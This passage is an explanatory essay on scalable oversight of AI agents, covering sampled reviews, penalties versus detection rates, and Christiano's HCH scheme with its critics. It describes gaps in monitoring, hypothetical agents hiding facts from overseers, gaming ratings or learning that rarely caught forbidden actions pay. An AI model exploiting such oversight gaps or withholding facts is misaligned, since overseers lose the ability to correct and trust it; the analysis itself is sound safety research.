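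The researchers also tried using the careful labels on the examples where the model was least certain. With $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error. An overseer who chose all her reviews this way would lose the guarantee of random selection, because an agent might be confidently wrong in cases she never reviews. She would do better to keep part of the budget for random checks.

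Larger models needed fewer labels, which supports Shlegeris's suggestion. On a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 careful examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what the much larger Llama-3 70B knew. For GPT-4o mini, ten examples were enough for 92% accuracy, though Mallen and Belrose caution that OpenAI's earlier training of the model may explain this. They think the examples show a model which parts of its existing knowledge to report, since so few can't teach it the subject.

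It is unclear how far these results apply to an overseer of agents. The tasks had simple answers that people could check, and the study did not test methods for exceeding 99% accuracy, which matters when one wrong approval can be disastrous. The cheap labels also came from a small AI model rather than from hurried people. Hurried people may all make the same mistake, such as approving code because it looks tidy, and collecting more of their ratings would then reinforce the mistake.

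Later studies found similar limits to automatic labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 human preferences and used it to label the rest of the data, much as Christiano's predictor stands in for the reviewer. Training on the probe's labels worked better than training directly on 1,000 human labels, but not as well as training on 2,500. The probe therefore made each human label worth between two and five labels used directly, at least on the dataset in this comparison. This gain is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gain in the example of the million actions.

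*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) tested simple text classifiers for African languages. Adding existing labels from other African languages made the first 25 to 100 labels in a new language as useful as several times that number. Once the new language had more than a few hundred labels of its own, adding labels from other languages made the classifier less accurate.

Theory gives some support to rating only a share of the cases. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models*, analysed a model that makes T decisions and can request correct labels for only a fixed share of them, with a rule for when to ask. They proved that the model's total shortfall against the best available policy grows at most roughly with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate, although a few decisions could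 still be very bad.

### When the long review can miss the fault

Suppose an eight-hour review finds a forbidden action only with probability *p*. The agent gains *g* from the action if the reviewer misses it. If the reviewer finds it, the agent gets no gain and pays a penalty *P*. On average, the action earns the agent

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pP*,

which is negative only if *P* is greater than *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. When the review finds half of all forbidden actions, any penalty larger than *g* is enough. When it finds one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 99*g*. (The rule of *g*/*q* for random checks gives 100*g*, because there the agent keeps its gain even when the overseer catches it.) Saunders traces the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain.

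In Christiano's loop, *p* doesn't depend on what share of actions people review, because the agent acts on the rating it would expect if reviewed. The share does matter if the agent also earns a quick, superficial reward for every action that nobody reviews. If people review one action in a thousand and catch 90% of the forbidden ones they see, *p* falls to 0.0009, and the penalty has to be more than 1,100 times the gain.

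An agent that learns by trial and error will have difficulty learning from such penalties. If *p* = 0.01 and the penalty is 198*g*, twice the minimum, the action loses the agent about *g* on average but brings a gain 99 times out of 100. An agent that tries it 50 times has a 60% chance of never being penalized, and will then have learned that the action is worth taking.

According to a commenter on Saunders's proposal, the agent needs about Var/ε² examples to estimate the average reward of an action to within ε, where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Here the variance is about 392*g*², so the agent needs about 400 attempts to tell that the average is below zero. If *p* were one in a million, it would need about 4 million. Raising the penalty further doesn't help much, because the agent can't learn from a penalty until it has received one, which takes about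 1/*p* attempts.

Very large penalties also disrupt the rest of training. If developers shrink all rewards so that a penalty of 198*g* counts as 1, an ordinary gain of *g* counts as only about 0.005, and the agent learns little from the everyday differences between good and mediocre work.

Saunders suggested showing the agent made-up cases of plagiarism with their penalties, in addition to relying on it to understand the rule in advance. The commenter doubted that this would be enough, since the agent might learn only that those kinds of plagiarism are punishable, and the overseer most wants to prevent the kinds nobody has thought of.

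Penalties can also discourage good work. In Saunders's example, an agent can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. It might accidentally repeat one of the many books on Shakespeare, so it chooses the blog post even when the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. In the tradition Gary Becker began in 1968, the authorities can set the chance of detection and the size of the fine independently, and higher fines typically deter more crime. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a setting where the two are linked, because severe punishment narrows the range of possible monitoring, and crime can rise as a result. Something similar could happen with AI if large penalties made reviewers hesitate to report doubtful cases.

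An overseer gains more by catching more forbidden actions than by punishing them harder. If longer reviews raised *p* from 0.01 to 0.5, the minimum penalty would fall from 99*g* to *g*. With the penalty set at twice the minimum, the agent would need about nine attempts to learn from it instead of 400.

### What more hours cannot supply

For some faults, *p* hardly rises no matter how long the review lasts, because the rater never sees the relevant fact. Hugh could have studied his inspection report for another week without learning about the crack Arthur saw in the photograph.

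A few more hours won't teach an overseer who knows no cryptography to spot a subtly weak encryption scheme. Predicting her judgement doesn't help, since an accurate predictor will approve the weak scheme just as she would. A review long enough for her to learn the subject might take years, and no one could collect real examples of such reviews to train a predictor. One proposed solution is to divide the work among copies of the overseer.

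Very long deliberation could also change what the overseer wants. In his 2014 essay on approval-directed agents, Christiano warned that the conclusions he would reach after extremely long reflection might be unexpected. Thinking harder, or discovering he was part of a thought experiment, might alter his priorities. He might care less about the real world, or become convinced he was living in a simulation. The agent would then follow the judgement of someone whose aims no longer matched those of the person it was supposed to serve.

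He replied by asking for much less reflection. A few hours at his desk, under completely normal conditions, is close enough to real life that he wouldn't expect his values or beliefs to go far astray. A short period is also easier to predict and leaves less time for unanticipated lines of thought. He expected developers to move gradually to more powerful and unusual overseers. Small changes are more predictable, and people can make each one with the help of better assistants than they had for the last.

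A few hours at a desk is also an amount of time that people can actually spend. When a real reviewer takes eight hours over a random sample of actions, others can read her reasons and ask her about any conclusion that seems strange. Nobody can do this for a prediction of what a reviewer would conclude after a thousand years of thought. Google DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight assumes an unlimited ability to reflect, so it is easier to use safely as a direction for improvement than as a literal instruction.

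Gradual change can still produce an overseer whose values the first would have rejected, even if each overseer differs only slightly from the one before and approves of the next step. Some of this change could be real moral or factual learning, which is what the extra time is for. To tell learning from drift, people would have to examine the reasons for each change, and those reasons may become harder to follow as the overseers become more capable.

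## Copies of the overseer that consult one another

Christiano also proposed a way to put a lot of thought into a rating without anyone having to think for long. Hugh gets a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he could consult the same machine. In effect, Hugh can question a copy of himself, who can question further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post first published in January 2016.

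Each copy starts with Hugh's memories and habits of mind, receives one question and returns one answer. Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, because the result depends on whom the machine imitates and how long each copy may think. He added that, under the definition, the time a copy spends waiting for answers doesn't count toward its limit. Otherwise, the top copy's limit would have to cover the work of every copy below it.

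Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained the idea in an interview with Daniel Filan, using the example of deciding where to go on holiday. One copy looks up the price of flights, another compares climates, and a third checks travel restrictions. The person who asked then uses their answers to choose a destination. Any of these copies can ask further copies for help, so the questions form a tree.

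### How the questions come to an end

Every copy is Hugh, so copies given the same question respond the same way. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, asked how the process could stop. If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, the simulated Hugh will do the same, and nobody will answer it. A commenter called Vaniver agreed that passing questions on unchanged creates an infinite tower of copies that never does any work.

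In Vaniver's solution, Hugh answers any question he can. When a question is too complicated, he divides it into smaller ones, sends each to the machine and works out his answer from the replies. A copy of Hugh doesn't need to know how deep he is in the tree of questions, because he can tell from the question whether to answer it or divide it.

Suppose Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it directly, but he sees that it would follow from three simpler results, A, B and C, so he asks a copy of himself about each. The copy who receives A is also stuck, and asks about three still simpler results. One of these is easy enough for the next copy to prove, and that copy sends the proof back to the one working on A. A copy who can't make progress can report that instead.

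Kennaway observed that the process must end if each new question is "smaller" than the last, on a scale where nothing can keep shrinking forever. For example, a chain of whole numbers that starts at 20 and falls at every step reaches zero within 20 steps. Everyday questions are harder to rank by size. "Is this supplier honest?" may lead to "Do its auditors trust it?", which may lead back to the first question. Vaniver suggested that copies could pass along the whole trail of questions so far, so that a copy can notice when the trail loops.

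A budget also forces the process to stop. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, which reviews ways of building such systems from real workers, each question comes with a limit on how many further calls it may cause. A worker with 100 calls might assign 30 of them to one sub-question and get back whatever that branch doesn't use. If every worker just passes the question on, the calls run out without an answer, so the workers still have to divide the question sensibly.

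Kennaway also objected that even if the machine simulates Hugh faster than Hugh can think, the result is only the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner. That would be a large gain for an overseer whose agent can't wait. A separate doubt is whether many copies with a day each can match one person who thinks for years.

### One contract, rated by seven copies

Suppose Hugh owns a small chain of clinics. His agent, Arthur, proposes signing a 600-page contract with a company that would store patient records for five years. As in the bridge example, Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes. He gives 1 to signing a sound contract, 0.99 to sending the contract back for changes, and 0 to signing one that bankrupts the clinics.

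Each copy of Hugh has one hour. Reading the whole contract at two minutes a page would take 20 hours, so the copy at the top reads only Arthur's summary and the table of contents, then asks three questions. Each question includes the full contract. Christiano's earlier version of the idea, an Arbital essay called *Implementing our considered judgment*, allows this because a question can be a file of up to one gigabyte.

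Two of the copies can answer within the hour. The third has to find the most the clinics could owe, and he asks three questions of his own.

| Question | What the copy reads | What he returns |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract provide what the clinics need, and at what price? | The description of the service and the price list | Yes, for 4% less than they pay now |
| What would it cost to leave early? | The pages on ending the contract | Three months' fees |
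| What is the most the clinics could owe if something goes wrong? | The replies to the three questions below | There is no limit, and about a 3% chance of bankruptcy |
| Which clause could make the clinics pay more than the fees? | The contents page and the sections on liability | The clause on page 412, which makes them pay all "Protected Losses" |
| What are "Protected Losses"? | Page 412 and the definitions on page 588 | Patients' claims after any theft of records, even one that the storage company caused |
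| How likely is such a theft within five years, and could the clinics pay the claims? | Published figures on thefts and the clinics' accounts | About 3%, and they could not |

The copy at the top can now work out his ratings. Signing has a 97% chance of turning out well and a 3% chance of ruin, so its expected rating is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97. Sending the contract back gets 0.99. Arthur, who predicts both ratings, asks the storage company to remove the clause on page 412. If the company agrees and the copies find no other danger, the rating for signing rises to 1.

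The whole tree took at most seven hours of thought, and nobody read the entire contract. Each copy saw only his own question, the pages he opened and the replies to anything he asked. The copy who looked up "Protected Losses" never learned that the clinics might go bankrupt.

If the copy who searched for clauses about payment had missed page 412, the copy above him would have reported no serious danger, and Hugh would have given the contract a high rating. Ought warns that a mistake at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that a mistake lower down can do the same if the workers who use the mistaken answer aren't careful. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake, independently of the others, and any such mistake ruins the rating. Seven copies would then get the rating right about 70% of the time, but a tree of 111 copies would do so only about 0.3% of the time.

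Larger trees therefore need a lot of checking. Christiano's essay on considered judgement suggests that before each step, a copy could ask whether the step might introduce an error. Copies could also repeat a check in a different way. For example, Hugh might give ten pages of the contract to each of 60 copies and ask for every sentence that could cost the clinics money. If a copy found a clause that wasn't in the first search's results, Hugh would know that the first search was incomplete.

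Varying the method is important because copies of the same person are likely to make the same mistakes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research, describes the aim of combining agents that are each right perhaps 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. If 11 such agents made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. But 11 copies of Hugh who read the same clause may all misunderstand it in the same way, and a vote would not correct that mistake.

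A group of copies can also go wrong even when each one does what he was asked. In an example from the FAQ, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, increases the number by counting every view three times. Hugh could reduce this risk by saying in each question why he needs the answer, but the copies would then have more to read.

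Christiano compared the problem to computing with unreliable parts, which works only if checking removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition was that careful people could remove errors faster than they made them. That seems plausible for a contract, where a copy can settle a question by reading page 412, but less plausible when the checker must rely on the same uncertain judgement as the person he is checking.

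### Three million years of work in ten days

A commenter on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it, asked what a limited version could achieve. In this version the tree has ten levels, and each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the level below. There is one person at the top, then ten, then a hundred, and so on down to a billion at the bottom. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1)/9 = 1,111,111,111 people.

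A single answer therefore takes about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly 3 million person-years. The people at the bottom level do nine-tenths of this work and have nobody to ask.

The elapsed time can be much shorter. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the people on each level work at the same time, and the answer is ready after about ten days. It takes longer if some questions depend on earlier answers, as in the contract example, where a copy had to find the clause on page 412 before he could ask what its terms meant. If every person in the large tree needed two rounds of questions, the elapsed time would roughly double with each added level and reach 1,023 days, or almost three years. If everyone waited for each answer before asking the next question, no two people would work at the same time, and the answer would take the full 3 million years.

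These figures leave out the time people spend waiting. This is awkward with real workers, because someone who waits a week for replies can spend the week thinking. Ought prefers to give the replies to a new worker, along with the first worker's notes. This keeps each person's thinking time short but loses anything the first worker understood and didn't write down.

Christiano guessed that cousin_it's tree could do something like take a person from no calculus to general relativity, assuming the copies could send each other richer messages than plain questions and answers. He said that this depended on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic than he was. cousin_it was unsure how optimistic to be, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked how the people at each level would spend their day.

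The objection is serious because it concerns a limit on each copy, which adding more copies doesn't change. The copies have 3 million years in total, far more than the few years students need to learn general relativity, but each copy has at most a day to learn anything and starts with only what Hugh knows now. The copy at the top would have to use conclusions from a theory he had no time to learn, and recognise when they were wrong.

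### HCH as a definition of considered judgement

Christiano also used HCH to define a person's enlightened or considered judgement, meaning what they would conclude after thinking a question through properly. He thought HCH was the best precise definition available, though he said it had plenty of problems. An earlier version, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, called it "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

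The definition of HCH starts from the fact that the answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather, the crew and congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. Before judging any of these questions, a person would like to have the right answers to all the related ones. HCH provides the closest substitute, the answers that the same person would give after the same process.

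In the essay on considered judgement, J is a function that takes any question and returns an answer. A person spends a few days on a question and can consult J as often as they like. R[J] is the function that gives the person's own answers under these conditions. It should be at least as good as J, because the person can use J's answers and also improve on them. J reflects the person's considered judgement if

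J = R[J],

which means that further thought, with J's help, leaves every answer unchanged. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium.

At least one such J exists if answers can be random, so that J gives each possible answer a probability. A small change in J's probabilities then changes the probabilities of the person's own answers only slightly, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some J stays the same when the person improves on it.

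This definition is easier to test than one based on what Hugh would conclude after a thousand years, because nobody can watch him think for that long. Given a candidate for J, the real Hugh can take any one question, consult J for a few days and see whether he reaches the answer that J gives. These conditions are close to ordinary life. The definition also reduces Christiano's worry that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, since no copy spends centuries thinking alone.

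HCH could also serve as the hypothetical Hugh in an approval-directed agent, with Arthur choosing the action HCH would rate highest. According to Arbital, this is much more likely to lead to good actions than a version of HCH built by ordinary training. However, nobody can observe the ratings HCH would give, so developers can't use them as feedback and have to train on something more limited.

The equation J = R[J] can have more than one solution. Suppose Hugh always passes the question "Is the bridge safe?" to the machine and repeats its reply. If J answers yes, so does Hugh, and the equation holds for this question. It also holds if J answers no. The endless tower that Vaniver described leaves the answer undetermined.

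The same thing can happen when Hugh does real work. To find out whether White can win a game of chess from some position, Hugh can ask about each position White could move to, while other copies consider Black's replies. A copy who sees checkmate reports the result. If every chain of questions ends in a finished game, only one set of answers is consistent, and it is correct. But pieces can move back and forth, so a position can come up again. One copy may then say White wins because the next position is winning, while the copy asked about that next position says White wins because it leads back to the first. Their answers are consistent even if White can never force checkmate.

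In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked whether HCH might have strange solutions. In one, HCH could be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Others might contain an answer that manipulates whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the questions don't keep getting smaller. He said that people have to rule out any bad solution, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

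A limit on depth removes the ambiguity. The copies at the bottom have no machine, so their answers depend only on Hugh and the question. Those answers determine what the copies one level up will say, and so on to the top. But a copy at the bottom may have to guess the answer to a question he would have liked to divide further.

Christiano described a way that circular questions could be useful, though he considered it dangerous. After searching for the best plan, Hugh could ask the machine the same question he is trying to answer, "What is the best plan?", and adopt its reply if it is better than his own. An inferior plan can't survive this process if Hugh has any chance of finding the best one, because he would replace it. But Hugh can only choose the plan that looks best to him, so the process may settle on one that is extremely persuasive and wrong. An agent that searches for actions its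 overseer will overrate poses a similar problem.

Even a unique solution may be unwise. Christiano's essay gives the example of a four-year-old, whose considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. She would also play chess badly, however many copies of herself she consulted. Christiano thought there was a good chance that adults are different, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have a few days to use the answer. If he is wrong, copies of an adult would fail at hard questions much as copies of the child would.

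### What the copies still do not know

Copies are most useful when the overseer has access to the evidence but lacks the time to examine it. In the contract example, Hugh could have found the clause on page 412 himself with 20 hours to read. Copies also help when the overseer's attention is too narrow. An overseer thinking about price may never consider theft, but he can assign one copy to the price and ask another what he has overlooked.

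Copies of the overseer don't help if only the agent knows the important fact, as with the cracked bridge support. Suppose Arthur had read a message from a former employee of the storage company saying that its backups don't work, and had left this out of his summary. Every copy of Hugh could read the contract perfectly and still approve it.

Christiano noted in his essay that a person's considered judgement can't supply a missing fact, such as the exact weight of Mars, without evidence. He doubted that this was a real drawback, because a machine that asks what to do can be told to run an experiment, which it would have to run anyway to learn the result. That reply works when the machine lacks the fact too, but not for the storage contract, where Arthur already has the message and can act on it while Hugh doesn't know about it.

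If Arthur keeps a record of everything he reads, Hugh can divide the record among his copies, and one of them may find the message. But no record will contain what the agent learned in training and never wrote down. Barnes made a similar point about debate, a related method in which two AI models argue in front of a judge. A model may rely on a rule of thumb only because the rule worked on all its training data, and the judge would have to go through that data to check the rule. According to the FAQ, describing an agent's thinking in terms people can follow is a major open problem in Christiano's research.

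## What the copies may tell one another, and whether many can replace one long thinker

In the contract example, each copy of Hugh answered one question and did nothing else. Christiano later extended the definition so that copies can hold longer conversations and refer to material they haven't read, and he called this version strong HCH. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways researchers use the idea, people now call the original version weak HCH. The difference affects how much a group of copies can compute, and it matters in a dispute about whether many people who each think for a day can do the work of one person who thinks for years.

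### Questions, answers and notes

When copies exchange only one question and one answer, the question has to contain everything the recipient needs. Ought assumes each worker has 15 minutes. Under that limit, the workers can't sort a list of a million names, because the first worker would run out of time long before she finished reading it.

Workers can also form a line instead of a tree. The first worker spends 15 minutes on the problem and leaves notes, and the next reads the notes and carries on. For three workers, Ought writes this as

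f(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init"))),

where *x* is the problem and each H is one worker's 15 minutes. The number tells the worker how many others will follow, and the last item is the notes so far, which start out empty. Ought considers this much more powerful than a single worker, because the line can be as long as anyone likes, provided that each worker has time to read the old notes and write new ones.

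Meeting that condition takes a lot of time. If each worker has 15 minutes and spends five reading the notes and another five writing them, only five are left for new thought. A line of 96 workers would then put in 24 hours and make 8 hours of progress. Harder problems would leave even less time for new thought, because each worker would have more to hand over in the same 15 minutes.

### Copies that remember

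In strong HCH, a copy persists after answering. Hugh can keep a reference to the copy and send it another message, and the copy will remember what it has already read and said. Hugh can also pass the reference to another copy, which can then question a copy it didn't create.

Suppose the storage company offers to limit what the clinics could owe under the clause on page 412 to one year's fees. Hugh can ask the copy who studied that page whether the limit is low enough. In weak HCH, he would have to explain everything to a new copy, who would also have to read the clause.

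Christiano's design saves each copy before and after every exchange. When copy A answers a question, Hugh gets a reference to A′, who remembers the exchange, but he can still consult the original A, who doesn't. He can ask A′ about the limit, then go back to the same saved A′ and ask about insurance, and neither conversation will influence the other. Nobody can rewind a real worker, so Ought would again hand the written record to somebody new.

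Memory also lets a copy learn. If a copy spends an hour thinking about each of 10,000 messages, it builds up 10,000 hours of experience. That is about five years of full-time work, long enough to learn a good deal of law.

One reader of Christiano's proposal worried that this defeats the purpose. Hugh could keep sending the same copy the message "please continue", and would then be relying on one very long thinker instead of a group that divides the question. The reader suspected that the change makes the system more capable but less secure, and the worry seems justified. Much of weak HCH's appeal is that no copy thinks for long enough to become a different sort of person. Hugh could restore some of that protection by limiting how many messages each copy may receive, but this would also limit how much a copy can learn.

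### Pointers to things a copy need not read

In strong HCH, a message can contain pointers as well as text. A pointer is a tag, such as [green], that stands for another message or another copy. A copy that receives a pointer sees only the tag until it opens the pointer, and it can pass the pointer on unopened. At each step, a copy can open a pointer, create a new copy, send a message to a copy and see its reply, or finish by answering whoever asked.

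Pointers solve the problem of the million names. To merge two sorted lists, a copy compares the name at the top of each, puts a pointer to the alphabetically earlier one at the front of the result, and asks another copy to merge what remains. To sort the full list, copies split it in half, sort each half the same way and merge the halves. This takes about 20 million comparisons at most, and no copy has to look at more than two names. Ought applies the same idea to books by giving a copy the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, which the copy can open or pass to someone else.

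Copies save time by each reading only part of the material, so they can miss connections between the parts. Suppose page 90 of the storage contract lets the company move the records to any country, and page 430 makes the clinics pay any fine imposed where the records are kept. Each page looks harmless alone, so copies that read only one page each will report no problem.

Hugh could give each pair of pages to a copy. A 600-page contract has 179,700 pairs, which would take about 12,000 hours at four minutes a pair. If the danger depended on three pages, there would be about 36 million combinations, and checking them at six minutes each would take 3.6 million hours. A lawyer who reads the contract from the beginning might notice the danger at page 430 because she remembers page 90. Hugh's copies can avoid checking every combination, for example by listing every obligation and then looking up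 whatever could enlarge it. But they will then find only the kinds of connection that one of them thought to look for.

### A workspace that later workers can correct

In the basic tree, a copy's answer is final once sent. Ought suggests keeping every worker's page open so that others can improve it. The group begins with an empty answer. Each worker sees one page and makes a small improvement, or passes if she can't think of one. If she changes an answer that another page relies on, the system marks the other page as stale, and a later worker updates it. If somebody discovered page 412 late, the correction would travel up the tree page by page until it changed Hugh's rating.

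No worker sees more than one page, so none of them can tell which page most needs attention. A program has to choose, even if it only cycles through the pages in turn. Ought thinks this choice could greatly affect the system's efficiency.

A workspace can also hold more knowledge than any one of its users. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, considers how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could build a rocket. It suggests that the knowledge accumulates in a shared memory while each person does small tasks, like an ant in a colony. The FAQ's author admits to being somewhat confused about the details. This partly answers the objection that nobody can learn calculus in a day, since no single copy would have to. But if nobody in the group understands the rocket, Hugh can't use his own understanding to check the group's conclusion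 and has to trust the procedure that produced it.

Shared pages are also risky because a worker may change something without seeing why others need it. Christiano avoided this by making every message permanent. A copy who wants a different list has to create a new one and leave the old one unchanged. Each copy then only has to work out which reply would most help whoever asked. If copies could alter shared memory, each would also need to know how all the others were using it, and Christiano knew of no comparably simple rule for that.

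Some faults can't be seen from any single page and can arise even when every worker acts sensibly. Ought proposes a command that turns the entire tree into an object that copies can examine for such faults. It also notes that this may be circular, because the copies would have to examine a huge tree in small pieces, and if they could already do that well, they might not have needed the help.

### Dividing a single decision

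Christiano combined copies that have memory with the use of pointers in a method he called meta-execution. Normally, one copy looks at a question and decides what to do next. In meta-execution, a tree of copies makes that decision. The system gives them the question "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The pointer [red] leads to everything the agent remembers, and [blue] leads to the message it just received. The copies open whatever parts they need and send each other questions until they agree on a reply. The system carries out that reply, updates the agent's memory and starts again.

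Having each copy read only a small piece of a message is meant partly to make the group more capable and partly to make it more secure. A message might contain text that would mislead or manipulate anyone who read it, and this is less likely to happen if each copy reads only a small piece. In Ought's illustration, a question is split into a pointer to its first word and a pointer to the remaining words, and the first word is split in the same way into its first letter and the remaining letters.

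The system reads the group's reply in the same piecemeal way. It asks for the first character, then for the number a computer uses to represent that character. To find the number, the system asks whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd, and can then repeat these questions for half the number, rounded down. The number for "n" is 110, so identifying the letter takes 15 yes-or-no questions.

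Copies who work with such small pieces can't use much of what a person knows. One critic gave the example of a programmer debugging translation software. She can read a translated sentence and judge whether it sounds right. If it doesn't, she can check the parts of the program that produced it and judge each part's output the same way. Copies who see only a few words at a time can't judge the whole sentence this way, so it isn't clear how they would find the fault in an enormous tree.

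Christiano answered that he had often played a game in which somebody names a task that seems impossible to divide and he proposes a way to divide it. He said it seemed very hard to get stuck. This is some evidence that such tasks can be divided, but a proposed division may still fail in practice. According to the FAQ, Christiano also accepted that some parts of translation may come down to regularities that nobody can break down further, such as X commonly leading to Y.

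In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a sceptic complained of being unable to find a single concrete setup in which the whole plan works. Christiano's replies would answer one objection but seemed to make other difficulties worse. The trade-offs in choosing how copies communicate give this complaint some force. Showing each copy only a small piece protects it from manipulation but hides connections between the pieces. Long memories let copies learn but bring back the long, unobserved thinking that HCH was meant to avoid.

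### What the group could compute in principle

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used the theory of computation to compare these schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He modelled the human as a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. He also assumed the machine imitating the human performs perfectly.

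Under these assumptions, weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, as Hubinger showed in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. EXP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the length of the question. Strong HCH can solve every problem in R, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory. His proofs set a minimum, so either scheme might be able to do more.

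In the proofs, the copies imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Suppose Hugh wants to know what the machine is doing at step 1,000. The copy who receives this question asks other copies for the machine's state at step 999, the symbol at its current position and the symbols on either side. He then applies the machine's rule once and replies. The other copies work out step 999 from step 998 in the same way, and so on back to step 0, where the machine's starting setup is known.

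No copy has to see the whole tape, because each question contains only the original problem, a step number and a position. These numbers stay short even when the computation is huge. For example, 2^100 has only 31 digits. Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH had each copy pass on the entire tape as text, so it covered only problems that need a fairly short tape. In strong HCH, a copy can use pointers to pass on a tape of any length and open only the part where the machine is working, which removes the remaining limit on the size of the computation.

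If each copy answered only one question, a computation of 1,000 steps would need more than 10^300 copies, because every question leads to several questions about the previous step and the total more than doubles with each step. Nearly all of these copies would be answering questions that others had already answered, so Ought suggests storing answers and reusing them. In this example there are only about a million different questions. Pointers make reuse easier, because if a copy answers without opening a pointer, its answer applies whatever the pointer leads to.

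Commenters on Hubinger's post raised two objections. One noted that complexity theory describes how the work grows as problems get longer, whereas a person has fixed limits. The commenter could solve a very small example of a problem classed as hard, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is classed as easy. Another argued that no machine that can be built would reach the perfect performance the proofs assume, so the proofs don't show that a real system trained this way would be safe.

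The proofs show that copies can carry out a long computation even when there are limits on what they can send each other. But the copies in the proofs follow a program that somebody has already written. No such program exists for judging drug trials or contracts, so Hugh's copies would have to work out how to judge them.

### The case that long thought divides

Christiano's supporters expect copies to manage this because they think difficult insights are made of easier ones. The FAQ describes how a person might divide an unsolved problem in mathematics. She thinks of possible approaches, then tries each one, which gives her several new problems to treat in the same way. She can also divide the task of thinking of approaches, for example by picking out features of the problem and asking whether she has solved anything with similar features.

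One supporter explained the idea with an easier case, choosing where to buy a house. Suppose there are 200 possible cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and 20 questions to answer about each neighbourhood. A person with enough time could answer all 120,000 questions one after another. Copies could instead take one question each and report to a copy who judges the neighbourhood as a whole. Copies could then compare the 6,000 neighbourhoods in pairs, keeping the better of each pair, and have a winner after 13 rounds. No copy would think for very long, and the result could be about as good as the one person's.

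The FAQ also defends a much stronger claim, that an ordinarily clever person who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem with enough time. It supposes that someone with an IQ of 180 could do it in 2,000 years. If someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that this person makes in one, and the same ratio holds for IQs of 140 and 120, then the person with an IQ of 120 needs

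2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

The weak point is the assumption that extra time can always replace ability. If the proof requires an idea that the less able person would never have, or would not recognise as useful, giving her 100 times as many years won't help. The argument also concerns a single person who remembers what she has learned, whereas copies who think for a day each would have to pass all of it on in their messages.

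Ought has tested small versions of this with people. *Epistemology of HCH* mentions an experiment in which participants evaluated claims about film reviews while each saw only one step of the argument. This is a fair imitation of what a copy in the tree has to do. But film reviews are short and most adults can understand them, so the experiment doesn't test the critics' claim that copies can't replace years of study. *Epistemology of HCH* adds that such experiments should be judged as tests of how capable a group like this can be, not of whether its aims are right.

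### The case that it does not

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is one of the main critics of the idea that hard problems can be divided in this way. He compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone thinks briefly and has underlings who do the same. He agrees that many problems divide well. Assembly lines divide up manufacturing, and competitive markets divide up production among firms that never meet. But a plan that relies on division can fail if even one part of the problem can't be divided.

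If a problem has 200 essential parts and each has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all 200 are divisible is only about 13%. This assumes that the parts are independent and that there is only one way to divide the problem. Copies who got stuck could look for another way, so the true chance may be higher.

Critics also point out that a hundred people can easily match what one of them does in a month if that person may do the whole job. Matching one long thinker is harder for HCH because no copy may do a large share of the work.

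Much of the argument is about what can be learned from human organisations. Wentworth thinks that they work badly because coordination is hard, and that a major difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made the result better or worse. Wei Dai, a frequent commentator on Christiano's proposals, objected that people in organisations have different interests, so each has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. In economic theory, most of the inefficiency disappears if everyone wants the same thing, and copies of one person would want nearly the same thing.

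Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and didn't try to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant gave an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do, until they agreed that each person could do as they liked but would pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They had trusted each other all along, but with a price they could see how much a risk mattered to the others, which had been hard to find out by talking.

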